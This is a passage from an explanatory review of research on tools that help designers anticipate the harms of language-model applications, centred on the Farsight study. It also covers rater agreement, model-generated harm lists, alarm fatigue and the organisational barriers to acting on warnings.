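The participants noticed the change in their own thinking. A software engineer recalled starting from "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective", and said that after using Farsight they thought more about the people the product would affect. An AI researcher was first concerned with "protecting the AI company" and later thought about its users. A linguist who had been jumping between ideas began to work from uses to stakeholders to harms, and planned to keep doing so.

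Wang and colleagues have two explanations for the increase in cascading harms. Some of the suggestions described such harms, which surprised people and may have stayed in their minds. Participants also had to decide whether each suggestion made sense, which led them to ask what would happen next. For the toxicity classifier, Farsight suggested that a human resources department might use it to screen job applicants and unfairly reject some of them. One participant realised that the classifier would probably misjudge some social groups more often, which would undermine the company's attempts to hire a more diverse workforce. Another thought the company would eventually lose money by turning away good candidates.

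The difference in indirect stakeholders is easier to explain, because Lite does not suggest any. But more people in the Lite group were already thinking about indirect stakeholders during the first task, so fewer could start later. The comparison may therefore understate Lite's effect.

These results are less certain than the counts of harms. Each tool had only 14 users, and Wang and colleagues do not report significance tests for the six approaches. They did not tell the people who rated the harms which tool each participant had used, but they describe no similar precaution for the analysis of the transcripts. An analyst who expected Farsight to broaden people's thinking could have been slightly more likely to see signs of it.

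Several of the approaches also match Farsight's design. The sidebar has tabs for high-stakes uses and misuse, and participants had used it for up to 25 minutes before the final unaided task, so it is not surprising that they remembered the tabs. The increase in cascading harms is more impressive, because Farsight has no tab for them and its tree stops at the first harm for each person.

The guide also changed people's thinking in ways that a count of harms doesn't measure. Several guide users began to think more about under-represented social groups, and many described the list of harm types as a "mental checklist". The teacher with the essay tutor might benefit more from a reminder to consider pupils who are still learning English than from identifying three extra harms of other kinds.

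### What participants thought of the tools

The 28 people who had used two tools rated both. They found Farsight and Lite significantly easier to use than the guide. They also rated Farsight significantly more helpful than the guide, and Lite significantly more enjoyable. For each of these results, a randomly chosen rating of Farsight or Lite had a more than 70% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the guide.

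Farsight users especially liked the tree diagram. One said it matched how they thought about the problem, and another liked being able to open one branch at a time without feeling overwhelmed. Many participants also liked having the warnings next to their prompt, and one said of the sidebar, "Even if it's just sitting there, it would be educational." The incident reports got lower ratings than the other features, and some people felt anxious about harms they did not know how to prevent.

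Wang and colleagues compared the ratings with a statistical test designed for two separate groups, although the same people had rated both tools. This test probably made real differences harder to detect, so it is unlikely to explain the positive results. A bigger concern is that participants were comparing a new interactive tool from their own company with a long document. Most people would probably enjoy the new tool more, whether or not it taught them anything.

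How much people enjoy a tool and how useful they find it can also be poor guides to the quality of their work, as Lee and colleagues found with Privy. The unaided tasks are therefore more convincing evidence than these ratings or the self-ratings that Tang and colleagues collected for RiskLens.

### Beyond a single session

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) distinguishes efficacy from effectiveness. A tool has efficacy if it can produce the desired result under good conditions, such as a quiet session with a researcher, and effectiveness if it makes a difference when people use it in their work. The study covers 37 publications about 27 responsible-AI tools, and only four directly discuss effectiveness. Most focus on how easy a tool is to use, and they tend to study individuals even though people usually develop AI in teams.

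The Farsight experiment is better than most of this earlier research because it compared several tools and tested what people could do afterwards without them. But it still tested efficacy under controlled conditions. The participants worked alone on applications they had not chosen, and it is easier to criticise somebody else's email summariser than an idea you hope to build. In a real team, an engineer might also learn about a harm from a colleague, or find a serious one and fail to convince a manager that it matters.

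Participants did the final unaided task immediately after using Farsight, so its categories and examples were still fresh in their minds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a longer study to find out whether the improvement lasts. It might fade within a week, or grow if people saw Farsight every time they wrote a prompt.

The volunteers may also have been unusually receptive. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, argue that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for studies of such tools, and that earlier studies, including Farsight's, did not control for this. Wang and colleagues asked participants about their experience with responsible AI, but experience is different from motivation. Many participants said they had never tried to foresee the harms of an AI feature, so not all of them were enthusiasts,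 though all had agreed to spend at least an hour on the study.

Nahar and colleagues designed a later experiment to avoid some of these problems. They advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models in general, and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They analysed results from 29 practitioners, who looked for harms in their own projects with help from one of two kinds of story about AI harms. They assigned the kind of story at random and compared the two groups directly. Two months later, they asked participants whether they had changed anything or discussed responsible AI with colleagues.

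The Farsight results are hard to extrapolate to designers. The clearest change was that people who had been thinking about the system began to think about its users. Designers usually start with users, so they may gain less from this change. But they may know less than Google's engineers about how language models fail, in which case Farsight's news reports could help them more.

Every participant had instructions to look for harms, which is the biggest difference from ordinary work. Farsight's Alert Symbol is meant to catch the attention of people who aren't looking for them. The experiment shows what people can do after using Farsight, but not how many would open the sidebar unprompted. Researchers could find out by installing Farsight for people working on their own prompts, not mentioning harms, and counting how many click the symbol.

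## Are the harms these tools name the right ones?

A longer list of harms is better only if the extra entries are worth a designer's time. Researchers have tried to check this by having people rate the harms, but even specialists in responsible AI disagree about which are likely and which are serious.

### How far the raters agreed

After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 895 harms from their experiment. Three of their seven raters scored each one from 1 to 4 for likelihood and for severity. One participant had written that a wrong article summary might damage journalists' reputations. The raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Both averages are 2.7, near the middle of the scale, even though one rater dismissed the harm and the other two took it seriously.

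To measure agreement across all the harms, Wang and colleagues used weighted kappa, which compares the gaps between two raters' scores with the gaps that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters' scores) / (average squared gap if their scores were paired at random)

Squaring the gaps between ratings makes a three-point gap count nine times as much as a one-point gap. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all pairs of raters, the score averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. A score of 0.14 means the squared gaps were only 14% smaller than they would be by chance. On severity, one pair of raters scored 0.31, while another scored −0.23, which is worse than chance.

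A low kappa doesn't always mean that raters are far apart. Suppose two people rate four harms of the essay tutor (the scores are invented):

| Harm | Rater A | Rater B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils copy the tutor's phrasing | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Teachers stop reading the essays | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A comment upsets a pupil | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parents complain to the school | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The average squared gap is 1. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's also gives an average of 1, so kappa is 1 − 1/1 = 0, although the raters never differ by more than one point. Many scores in the sample of ratings that Wang and colleagues published are 3s, so this effect probably lowered their kappa too. But the sample also contains wide disagreements, like the one over journalists. Raters gave scores of 4, 1 and 3 for the likelihood that students would use the maths tutor to cheat and lose opportunities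 to learn.

In the same sample, raters who gave a harm the lowest score for likelihood usually also gave it the lowest score for severity. This is odd, because an unlikely harm can still be severe. These raters may have been rejecting the whole scenario instead of judging its likelihood and severity separately.

Vague descriptions may also have made agreement harder. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, told teams to describe each risk in enough detail for another developer to deal with it. For a companion chatbot, "mental health" was too broad, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. Their five raters reached 0.71 on Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank a set of items on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.64 between the raters'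 rankings. Kendall's W and kappa are not directly comparable, but the higher agreement suggests that raters can agree more than they did on the Farsight ratings.

### Why the quality of the harms is still uncertain

The raters' low agreement weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the harms people identified stayed the same after they used Farsight, because noisy ratings can hide a real change.

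A rough calculation shows how much they could hide. This kind of kappa behaves much like a correlation between two raters' scores. If that correlation is 0.14, the share of the variation in a three-person average that reflects a common view is:

(3 × 0.14) / (1 + 2 × 0.14) ≈ 0.33

Only about a third of the variation in likelihood ratings is common to the raters, and the rest is noise or personal opinion. For severity, the common share is about 0.23. To detect the same change in quality, a study with ratings like these would need roughly three times as many participants for likelihood, and more than four times as many for severity, as a study with perfectly reliable ratings. Wang and colleagues had 14 people per tool, so Farsight could have made the harms people identified noticeably better or worse without the results showing it.

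More raters would make the averages more stable but would not settle whose opinion should count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experts in fields such as education, or people likely to experience the harms, would have been better judges than specialists in responsible AI, but say they lacked the time and resources to recruit them. They also argue that people's backgrounds shape their judgments, so better raters would still disagree.

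That argument is stronger for severity than for likelihood. A teacher and a parent may never agree on how bad it is for a pupil to receive bland comments. But how often an AI summary gets an article wrong is a factual question, so testing the summaries could reduce disagreement among raters.

### Far-fetched suggestions

For the maths tutor, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers could use it to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this interesting and relevant, while others found it unrealistic and useless. One participant said that even a wrong suggestion was "helpful to think beyond the immediate use case".

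Whether a far-fetched suggestion helps probably depends on when it appears. During a brainstorm, it takes a few seconds to read and may lead to a better idea. From the scammer example, a designer could realize that the maths tutor might also explain an expensive loan to an honest customer and get the interest wrong. In an automatic warning, the same suggestion would give a busy person a reason to ignore the next warning. It would make sense for Farsight to keep its stranger ideas for the Harm Envisioner, which people open when they want to explore.

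Participants also disagreed about what counts as a harm. Farsight suggested that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was crucial, while others objected to counting harms to people who don't use the application. The raters scored a version of this harm 3, 3 and 4 for likelihood, so people can agree that something will probably happen and still disagree about whether it counts as a harm.

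People can still mislabel harms after agreeing on a set of categories. In *ECHO* (2025), a study in which people matched short scenarios to types of harm, participants sometimes chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence, even though they had attended a preparatory lecture and the researchers had refined the scenarios several times.

### Harms that are missing

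Users may never notice that the model has left out a harm, though they can delete one that seems far-fetched. To look for omissions, researchers need another list of harms to compare with the model's.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, used news coverage. They extracted descriptions of AI technologies and their negative effects from 17,590 articles, and asked GPT-4 for one harm for each of 514 descriptions. They judged 99% of its answers very plausible, but the mix of topics differed from the news:

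| Category | Share in the news sample | Share in GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on society | 42.0% | 26.7% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% |
| Economic effects | 9.9% | 24.5% |
| Problems in governing AI | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% |

The zeros are less worrying than they seem, because the last two categories contained only about ten and six of the 514 news examples, and GPT-4 could give just one short answer each time. It is reasonable for a model to name an obvious harm when asked for only one. News coverage is also an incomplete record of harm. But the test shows that plausible answers can lean heavily towards a few topics, such as job losses and privacy.

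Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, compared model-generated risks with a list from people. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners who also used companion chatbots named 244 risks of such chatbots. The language-model systems had produced matches for only 108 of these (44%). A single workshop would also have missed most of the list, since the eight averaged about 30 risks each.

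Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model's ideas less obvious. They started with five roles, such as developer and user, and had a language model play each one and name other people whom the chatbot might affect, then play those people too. The simulated people passed suggested risks to one another through a network, and a ranking method gave higher rank to risks from those who linked otherwise separate groups. When playing a parent, for example, the model suggested that a child might rely on the chatbot and miss out on real friendships.

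Five specialists in AI ethics had rated the practitioners' risks, and Zhou and colleagues used the ratings of the matching risks to compare the methods:

| Method | Novelty (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A single prompt | 2.32 |
| Several simulated people without the network | 2.98 |
| Network with five fixed roles | 2.36 |
| Network with 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Network with five roles and the people they suggested | 3.48 |

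With only five roles, the network was hardly better than a single prompt. Most of the improvement came from considering more people, so simpler tools that start with a list of stakeholders may get some of the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues treat the single prompt as typical of tools such as Farsight, but Farsight generates uses and stakeholders before it generates harms, so it may do better than the single prompt's 2.32.

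The scores cover only risks that matched something a practitioner had written, so a risk that only the model produced couldn't improve its result. Novelty here also means "not obvious" rather than "previously unknown". The parent's worry got the highest possible score, although researchers had already described similar harms.

### Do suggestions narrow people's thinking?

Wang and colleagues worry that a language model could draw attention to some kinds of harm and make people overlook others. Zhou and colleagues cite research on ordinary brainstorming in which language models helped people produce more ideas but made the ideas less varied. Experiments on harms have had more mixed results.

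In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that model-written stories broadened people's thinking. They asked 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, to describe the benefits and harms of healthcare applications. One group worked without help, another first read short stories about the applications helping or hurting someone, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts.

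Without stories, three of 17 types of harm accounted for 79% of the answers: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Zhao and colleagues measured the variety in each group with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. Entropy is higher when people spread their answers more evenly. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. An entropy of *H* is equivalent to 2 to the power of *H* equally common types, so these figures correspond to about five, eight and 13 types.

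That is a large difference, but a more varied list isn't necessarily more accurate. The two people who sorted the answers into types agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.44). The simulated experts may also have mentioned harms that participants then repeated.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a starting list influences what people think of next. They worked with 40 young chatbot users from mostly non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams, and gave each team a list of risks of a companion chatbot. Five teams got risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six got the same number of risks from the simulated network. The teams then started from the chatbot and repeatedly asked what would happen next.

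Teams with the model's list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones. But the model's list was easier to build on. It contained plain sentences such as "The chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger or crisis", while the practitioners' list included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams". Editing the practitioners' list better might have helped as much as using a language model.

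The teams seem to have followed their lists. The model's list had ten technical risks and the practitioners' had six. Teams with the model's list named an average of 3.5 risks of system failures and limitations, while the other teams named none. The practitioners' list included data breaches and privacy, which aren't in the published version of the model's list, and teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0). Any starting list seems to steer people, but because every team had one, the experiment can't show whether they would have thought more freely without it.

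Govers and colleagues did include teams without help. Six teams considered a companion chatbot and four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys, and half of the teams for each application could consult GPT-4.1. The chatbot teams with GPT-4.1 produced 48% more ideas, including benefits and remedies, but only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). Raters found their risks somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel or specific to chatbots. The kidney-allocation teams with GPT-4.1 listed 46 risks, compared with 42 for the teams without it. Their risks were more specific to the application, but about as plausible and severe. With so few teams, one unusually productive group could account for much of any difference.

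The people in these workshops tended to think of long-term effects on society, while GPT-4.1 mostly suggested failures of the AI model. A team that consulted it too early might therefore concentrate on technical faults, as most of the Farsight participants did before they used a tool. Several participants recognized this risk. One worried that the suggestions had displaced ideas the team would otherwise have had, and another said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said".

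Less than a quarter of the ideas came directly from GPT-4.1, partly because teams preferred to think for themselves first. Govers and colleagues recommend that a tool offer only hints at first and more substantial help once a team gets stuck. This would be easy to add to Farsight, which could prompt the teacher to list two or three harms before showing any of its own.

### Speaking for people who are absent

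AHA! and Zhou and colleagues' network both have a language model answer as if it were someone the application might hurt. One objection is that designers should ask those people instead. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang and Morgenstern, 2024) tested four language models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and found that models can misrepresent groups and "flatten" them, making their members seem more alike than they are. A model playing a pupil who is learning English might produce a reasonable worry about grammar corrections, but a real class would contain pupils with very different worries.

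Simulated experts carry a similar risk. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which is about security surveys, warns that readers could mistake a model's answers for a consensus among experts.

Zhou and colleagues reply that their network helps organisations prepare for consultation and doesn't replace it. An organisation can run the network before a workshop so that participants don't spend time listing obvious risks. If a simulated mental health advocate raises serious problems, the organisation also has a reason to recruit a real one. Zhou and colleagues say nobody should give the output to auditors or regulators as evidence of what affected people think, and they acknowledge that simulated people may be caricatures.

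This is a good reply for an organisation that then holds the workshop. A teacher with a 20-minute prototype probably won't, so she may only see the model's guesses about what pupils and parents think. Those guesses may still be better than nothing, because without the tool she might not have thought about parents at all. But she could also wrongly believe that she has taken their views into account. The list of stakeholders is therefore more useful to her than the views the model attributes to them. If the list includes pupils who are learning English, she can show two of them a sample comment and ask what they think.

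Collecting what people have written online about AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of harms from comments on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. The paper acknowledges that its list probably under-represents harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities.

### What better models can change

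Some complaints about these tools are probably out of date. Some harms that PaLM 2 wrote for Farsight were vague and repetitive, and Allaham and Diakopoulos judged that 79% of GPT-4's harms needed more explanation. In 2025, a participant who tried an early version of Govers and colleagues' tool said that everything GPT-4.1 generated was "at the very least, correct, if not new". The privacy experts who assessed Privy also gave high relevance scores to the risks that people had identified with GPT-4.1's help. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so irrelevant or generic suggestions should be less of a problem now. The weak results on kidney allocation may also be out of date, since they could reflect gaps in GPT-4.1's medical knowledge.

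A better model alone may not identify less obvious harms. GPT-4.1 made the chatbot teams' risks more plausible but not more novel. Zhou and colleagues improved novelty by changing which people the model considered, so the design of the tool may matter as much as the model.

Better models could do more to settle disputes about how likely a harm is. An AI agent could run Tan and colleagues' test on the essay tutor and show the teacher how much the feedback differed between groups. She would still have to decide how large a difference was acceptable, and whether to count the pupil in another class who feels left behind as harmed.

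## Why do people who have seen the warnings often not act on them?

A designer can read a warning, believe it and still release the application unchanged. Acting on a warning means changing the product or deciding not to build it. The obstacles to doing so differ from person to person, so a tool that removes one may leave another in place.

### Warnings without remedies

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, three participants pointed out that Farsight listed harms but offered no ways to address them. One said that "people have an empathy quota", and that raising awareness without offering remedies might use it up and leave less for more effective work. Another participant felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of possible harms. Someone else was glad to learn how people might misuse an application, but felt anxious and disappointed because "I can't do much about stopping them".

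Many participants thought of remedies anyway. For the toxicity classifier, two wanted people to be able to appeal if it got their posts removed, and two wanted a person to review its decisions. Two others thought prototypers should collect better and more varied examples of toxic text to put in the prompt. One participant planned to add instructions against biased output and data leaks. After listing more harms, the same person said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building.

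The participant who felt overwhelmed also proposed human review, and the one who felt anxious about misuse also suggested collecting better examples, so their helplessness seems to have depended on which harm they were considering. A developer can often improve a prompt that mislabels posts, but she can only keep a hate group from using her classifier to find recruits by restricting access or not releasing it. Farsight could make its lists less discouraging by separating the harms that a user can reduce by editing the prompt from those that require deciding whether to release the application at all.

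Wang and colleagues left remedies out because reducing the harms of language-model applications is still an open research problem. They suggest that participants may have looked for remedies themselves because editing the list made them feel responsible for dealing with the harms, or because the harms frightened them into wanting to do something. Security designers sometimes use fear deliberately to prompt action. But fear could also make people avoid the subject, especially if they see no next step. One participant remarked that people don't like thinking about bad things too much.

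The proposals were only intentions, since the participants were working on applications the researchers had chosen for them. Still, the proposals suggest that many people need only a little help to think of a possible remedy for a harm. Privy's planning questions provide that help for privacy risks.

### Alarm fatigue

Wang and colleagues compare the "empathy quota" to alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many that call for no action. Some of the best evidence on alarm fatigue comes from medicine, where computers record each alert and what the clinician did about it.

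Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Ignoring an alert is often the right decision, but clinicians used to ignoring alerts can miss one that matters, and some patients have died as a result.

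Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have time to sort through, and the useless ones make it harder to find the rest. If this is right, clinicians who get more alerts should accept a smaller share of them. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. In that case, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and then less often over time.

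The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If that effect compounds, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 7% after three more were added to each visit (20% × 0.7³). Acceptance also fell 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time.

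Some of the link between repetition and ignored reminders could arise because ignoring a reminder causes it to repeat. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a vaccine, the patient remains unvaccinated and the reminder may appear again at the next visit. Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

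More recent research suggests that the problem persists. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored or switched off alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described dismissing a reminder about resuscitation plans because it appeared when they had opened a patient's chart to look for something else.

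Farsight could easily cause the same problem. Its Alert Symbol updates with every run, so a teacher who tries her essay-tutor prompt 30 times in an afternoon, changing a few words each time, will probably see much the same numbers and headlines 30 times. She would also see a number on most of her other prompts if they are like the Google prompts that Wang and colleagues sampled.

The medical evidence suggests some remedies. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeats, and cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after irrelevant ones were removed. Farsight could hold back its warnings until an edit to the prompt brings up a different kind of incident, or until the user is about to share the prototype. Security researchers recommend varying how a warning looks, which should help with desensitisation but would do little for someone who gets too many warnings.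 Wang and colleagues recommend prioritising warnings that people can act on.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a clinician has a patient waiting and may have to dismiss an alert before continuing. Farsight's symbol appears beside the prompt and doesn't interrupt work, which makes it less annoying but easier to overlook.

The user studies of Farsight, AHA!, BLIP, RiskLens and Privy did not test for alarm fatigue over repeated use. Participants used the tools briefly with researchers, when the warnings were new and they had agreed to pay attention. Asking regular users whether the warnings bother them would not be enough to detect fatigue, because someone who has stopped looking at the Alert Symbol would have little reason to complain. In the hospital study, one clinician reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

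### "No concerns for this project"

Other people dismiss warnings from the start because they think responsible AI has nothing to do with their work. Nahar and colleagues saw this at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing three meetings of the team in charge of these practices, eight project meetings and four working sessions with a data scientist. They also interviewed staff.

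The organisation had templates, workflows and training materials. Members of the responsible-AI team explained the goals, coached data scientists through the steps and checked their progress. Even so, one data scientist filled in only the part of a design template about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after the work was done, just to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the templates only if she had to.

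Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the responsible-AI team attended. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is part of the reason. Many well-known stories about AI bias involve race or gender, so people whose projects use neither may conclude that they have nothing to worry about and overlook privacy, safety or unfairness to other groups. If so, Farsight's headlines could have the same effect. A teacher whose AI tutor comments on essays but doesn't write them may see only articles about pupils cheating with chatbots and decide that the warnings don't apply to her project.

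The study covers a single organisation, and the researchers could not record what people said. They observed only meetings and working sessions, so they would have missed a lunchtime conversation about fairness. The organisation had also asked them to help improve its responsible-AI process, which may have made them especially alert to signs that it was failing. But the skipped sections and backdated paperwork are specific actions that a lack of guidance does not easily explain, so giving these teams a longer list of harms would probably have achieved little.

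### Who can change the product

Designers may care about a harm but lack the power to prevent it. In *Privacy Starts with UI*, Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who design, build or study interfaces, most of them in Germany, about how they handle privacy. Many said that deadlines, hierarchy or fear of slowing the team down led them to go along with design decisions that made them uncomfortable. They had noticed the problem without any warning tool. One wanted users to have the best possible experience, but said "the business people want them to buy the most amount of things".

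Some of the designers had little say over privacy decisions. Legal teams, where companies had them, often controlled the wording and timing of consent requests, while engineers decided what was feasible. One participant "just waited around to hear back from legal". Privacy sometimes became a "hot potato" passed between teams until someone pasted legal text into a pop-up at the last minute. Designers in less experienced organisations had pushed for changes that "got ignored".

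The designers also wanted ready-made examples and checklists, because many were guessing or copying competitors. Maloku and colleagues responded with a catalogue of privacy patterns and a matching set of Figma components. These could help a designer who doesn't know how to write a clear consent screen, but they wouldn't help if the designer's manager wanted the screen to be unclear.

Privacy violations are also among the easier harms to raise at work. European designers can point to a data-protection law, and large companies employ people to deal with it. A designer who fears that an essay tutor will make pupils' writing more alike would probably find it harder to get anyone to listen.

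A designer who has seen a warning might take her concern to a product manager, who coordinates the work of designers and engineers and decides what they do first. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries. Earlier studies had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether to deal with an ethical concern, but those in this study tended to see themselves as "guardrails" that keep a team within standards set by more senior people.

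Some people assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Another said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", meaning releasing products. A designer can therefore pass a warning to a product manager who expects someone else to deal with it, and the product can go out unchanged without anyone deciding that the harm was acceptable.

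The survey gives some idea of what people manage to do in these conditions. The examples for the essay tutor are invented:

| Practice | Share who reported it | Example for the essay tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% | Remove pupils' names before sending essays to the model |
| Asking about the data or model | 38.3% | Find out whether anyone has tested the model on essays by English learners |
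| Testing for bias | 30.0% | Compare comments on the same essays with different descriptions of the pupil |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | Have a separate team review how the tutor works |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% | Have people try to make the tutor give harmful advice |

About one in five survey respondents reported taking none of the eight actions listed. Smith and colleagues think one person can do the first two practices in the table without much time or permission. The other three usually require money, training and several people. Survey respondents who reported clear incentives for responsible AI were more likely to test for bias or audit tools, but incentives had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy. This makes sense if people can do small things without a reward but need their employer's support for anything larger.

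Committed leaders, written principles and company policies were associated with more use of every practice. The strongest link was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so Smith and colleagues overstate the link when they describe a policy as making the practice 14 times more likely. If 5% of people without such a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of 0.76 for people with a policy, which is a probability of 0.76 / 1.76, or 43%. That share is still nearly nine times as high.

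The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that already worries about safety is likely to write a policy and also to pay for testing. The survey also relied on people's own accounts. A team can test its essay tutor for bias, find some and release it anyway, but the survey asked about activities such as audits and not about whether anyone had changed or abandoned a product because of the results.

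Similar complaints appear throughout the wider research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness has risen. In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, while people in the later ones could often explain why they mattered, even when they had no formal responsibility for them.

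More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams with little time do only superficial tests. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and some employees move to projects with better resources. Start-ups have even more trouble finding the time. Some companies have made progress, for example by creating specialist jobs or counting good documentation in performance reviews. These improvements depend on employers giving people time and credit for the work, which a warning in a prompt editor can't provide.

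The number of studies makes the pattern hard to dismiss, but the studies don't show how often a deadline or manager actually prevents a change. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. People are more comfortable telling an interviewer that they had no time than that they weren't interested. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, so they may not describe teams that build a prototype from a prompt in an afternoon. In principle, these teams have more time to fix problems, but their managers may just expect them to release products sooner.

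### Motivation or organisation?

Nahar and colleagues concluded from their observations that the main bottleneck is motivation. The organisation had guidance, procedures and tools, but people did not care enough to use them properly. Deng and colleagues argue that good practice depends less on any single tool than on whether an organisation provides conditions such as training, staff and clear responsibility. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since three researchers worked on both papers.

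Nahar and colleagues' observations fit either view. The coaching failed, which suggests that people lacked motivation. But the project teams were putting client deadlines first, and the developer who would use the templates only if required was evidently not required to. The organisation had made responsible AI available without making it an important part of the job, so data scientists may have ignored it because they correctly understood that their employer had other priorities.

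How researchers recruited participants probably explains some of the disagreement. Maloku and colleagues told people that the interviews were about privacy, so those who agreed to take part probably cared about it more than most designers do. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews may have attracted product managers with a particular interest in responsible AI. People who already care will naturally talk about the deadlines and managers that get in their way. Nahar and colleagues watched ordinary project teams. Many members of those teams had never tried to change anything, so they had no reason to run into those obstacles.

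The two views lead to different tools. If the main obstacle is motivation, a tool should focus on making its user care, for example by showing her a serious harm in her own project that she had not considered. Nahar and colleagues later tested vivid stories written for this purpose. If the main obstacle is the organisation, the warning has to reach someone who can change the product or delay its release. Deng and colleagues want researchers to study tools together with the rules about who may decide and where an employee can take a concern. Farsight can export the harms it lists as a text file, but nobody has to read the file or reply to it.

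Compulsory reviews and tools that make designers care about harms could each fail without the other. A designer who comes to care about harms she has no power to prevent may end up as anxious as some of the Farsight participants. A compulsory review may produce more templates that people fill in afterwards for clients.

Which approach matters more also depends on who is building the application. A teacher who makes an essay tutor for her own class can immediately rewrite its prompt or abandon it, so persuading her may be enough. A designer at a company that sells the tutor to schools may need a product manager's agreement to remove the grades, and the product manager may need permission to miss the launch date.

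## What makes people engage with the warnings and follow through?

Nahar and colleagues saw data scientists dismiss responsible AI as irrelevant to their projects, and looked for a way to make such people care. They use the term "non-champions" for practitioners who have no prior motivation or formal role in responsible AI. Non-champions tend to dismiss news stories about AI bias as other people's problem, so Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short stories in which a practitioner's own system hurts someone. They called these "sticky stories," after *Made to Stick*, a book about what makes ideas memorable.

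### The broken elevator

One story is about software that decides when a building's elevators need repairs. David is the only employee who uses the accessibility elevator. The software learns that hardly anyone rides it and delays its repairs so that engineers can work on busier elevators. David complains, but nobody acts because the system has marked his elevator as low priority. It breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours. His account spreads on social media. An investigation under US disability law then finds the same neglect in dozens of buildings, and the company has to pay millions.

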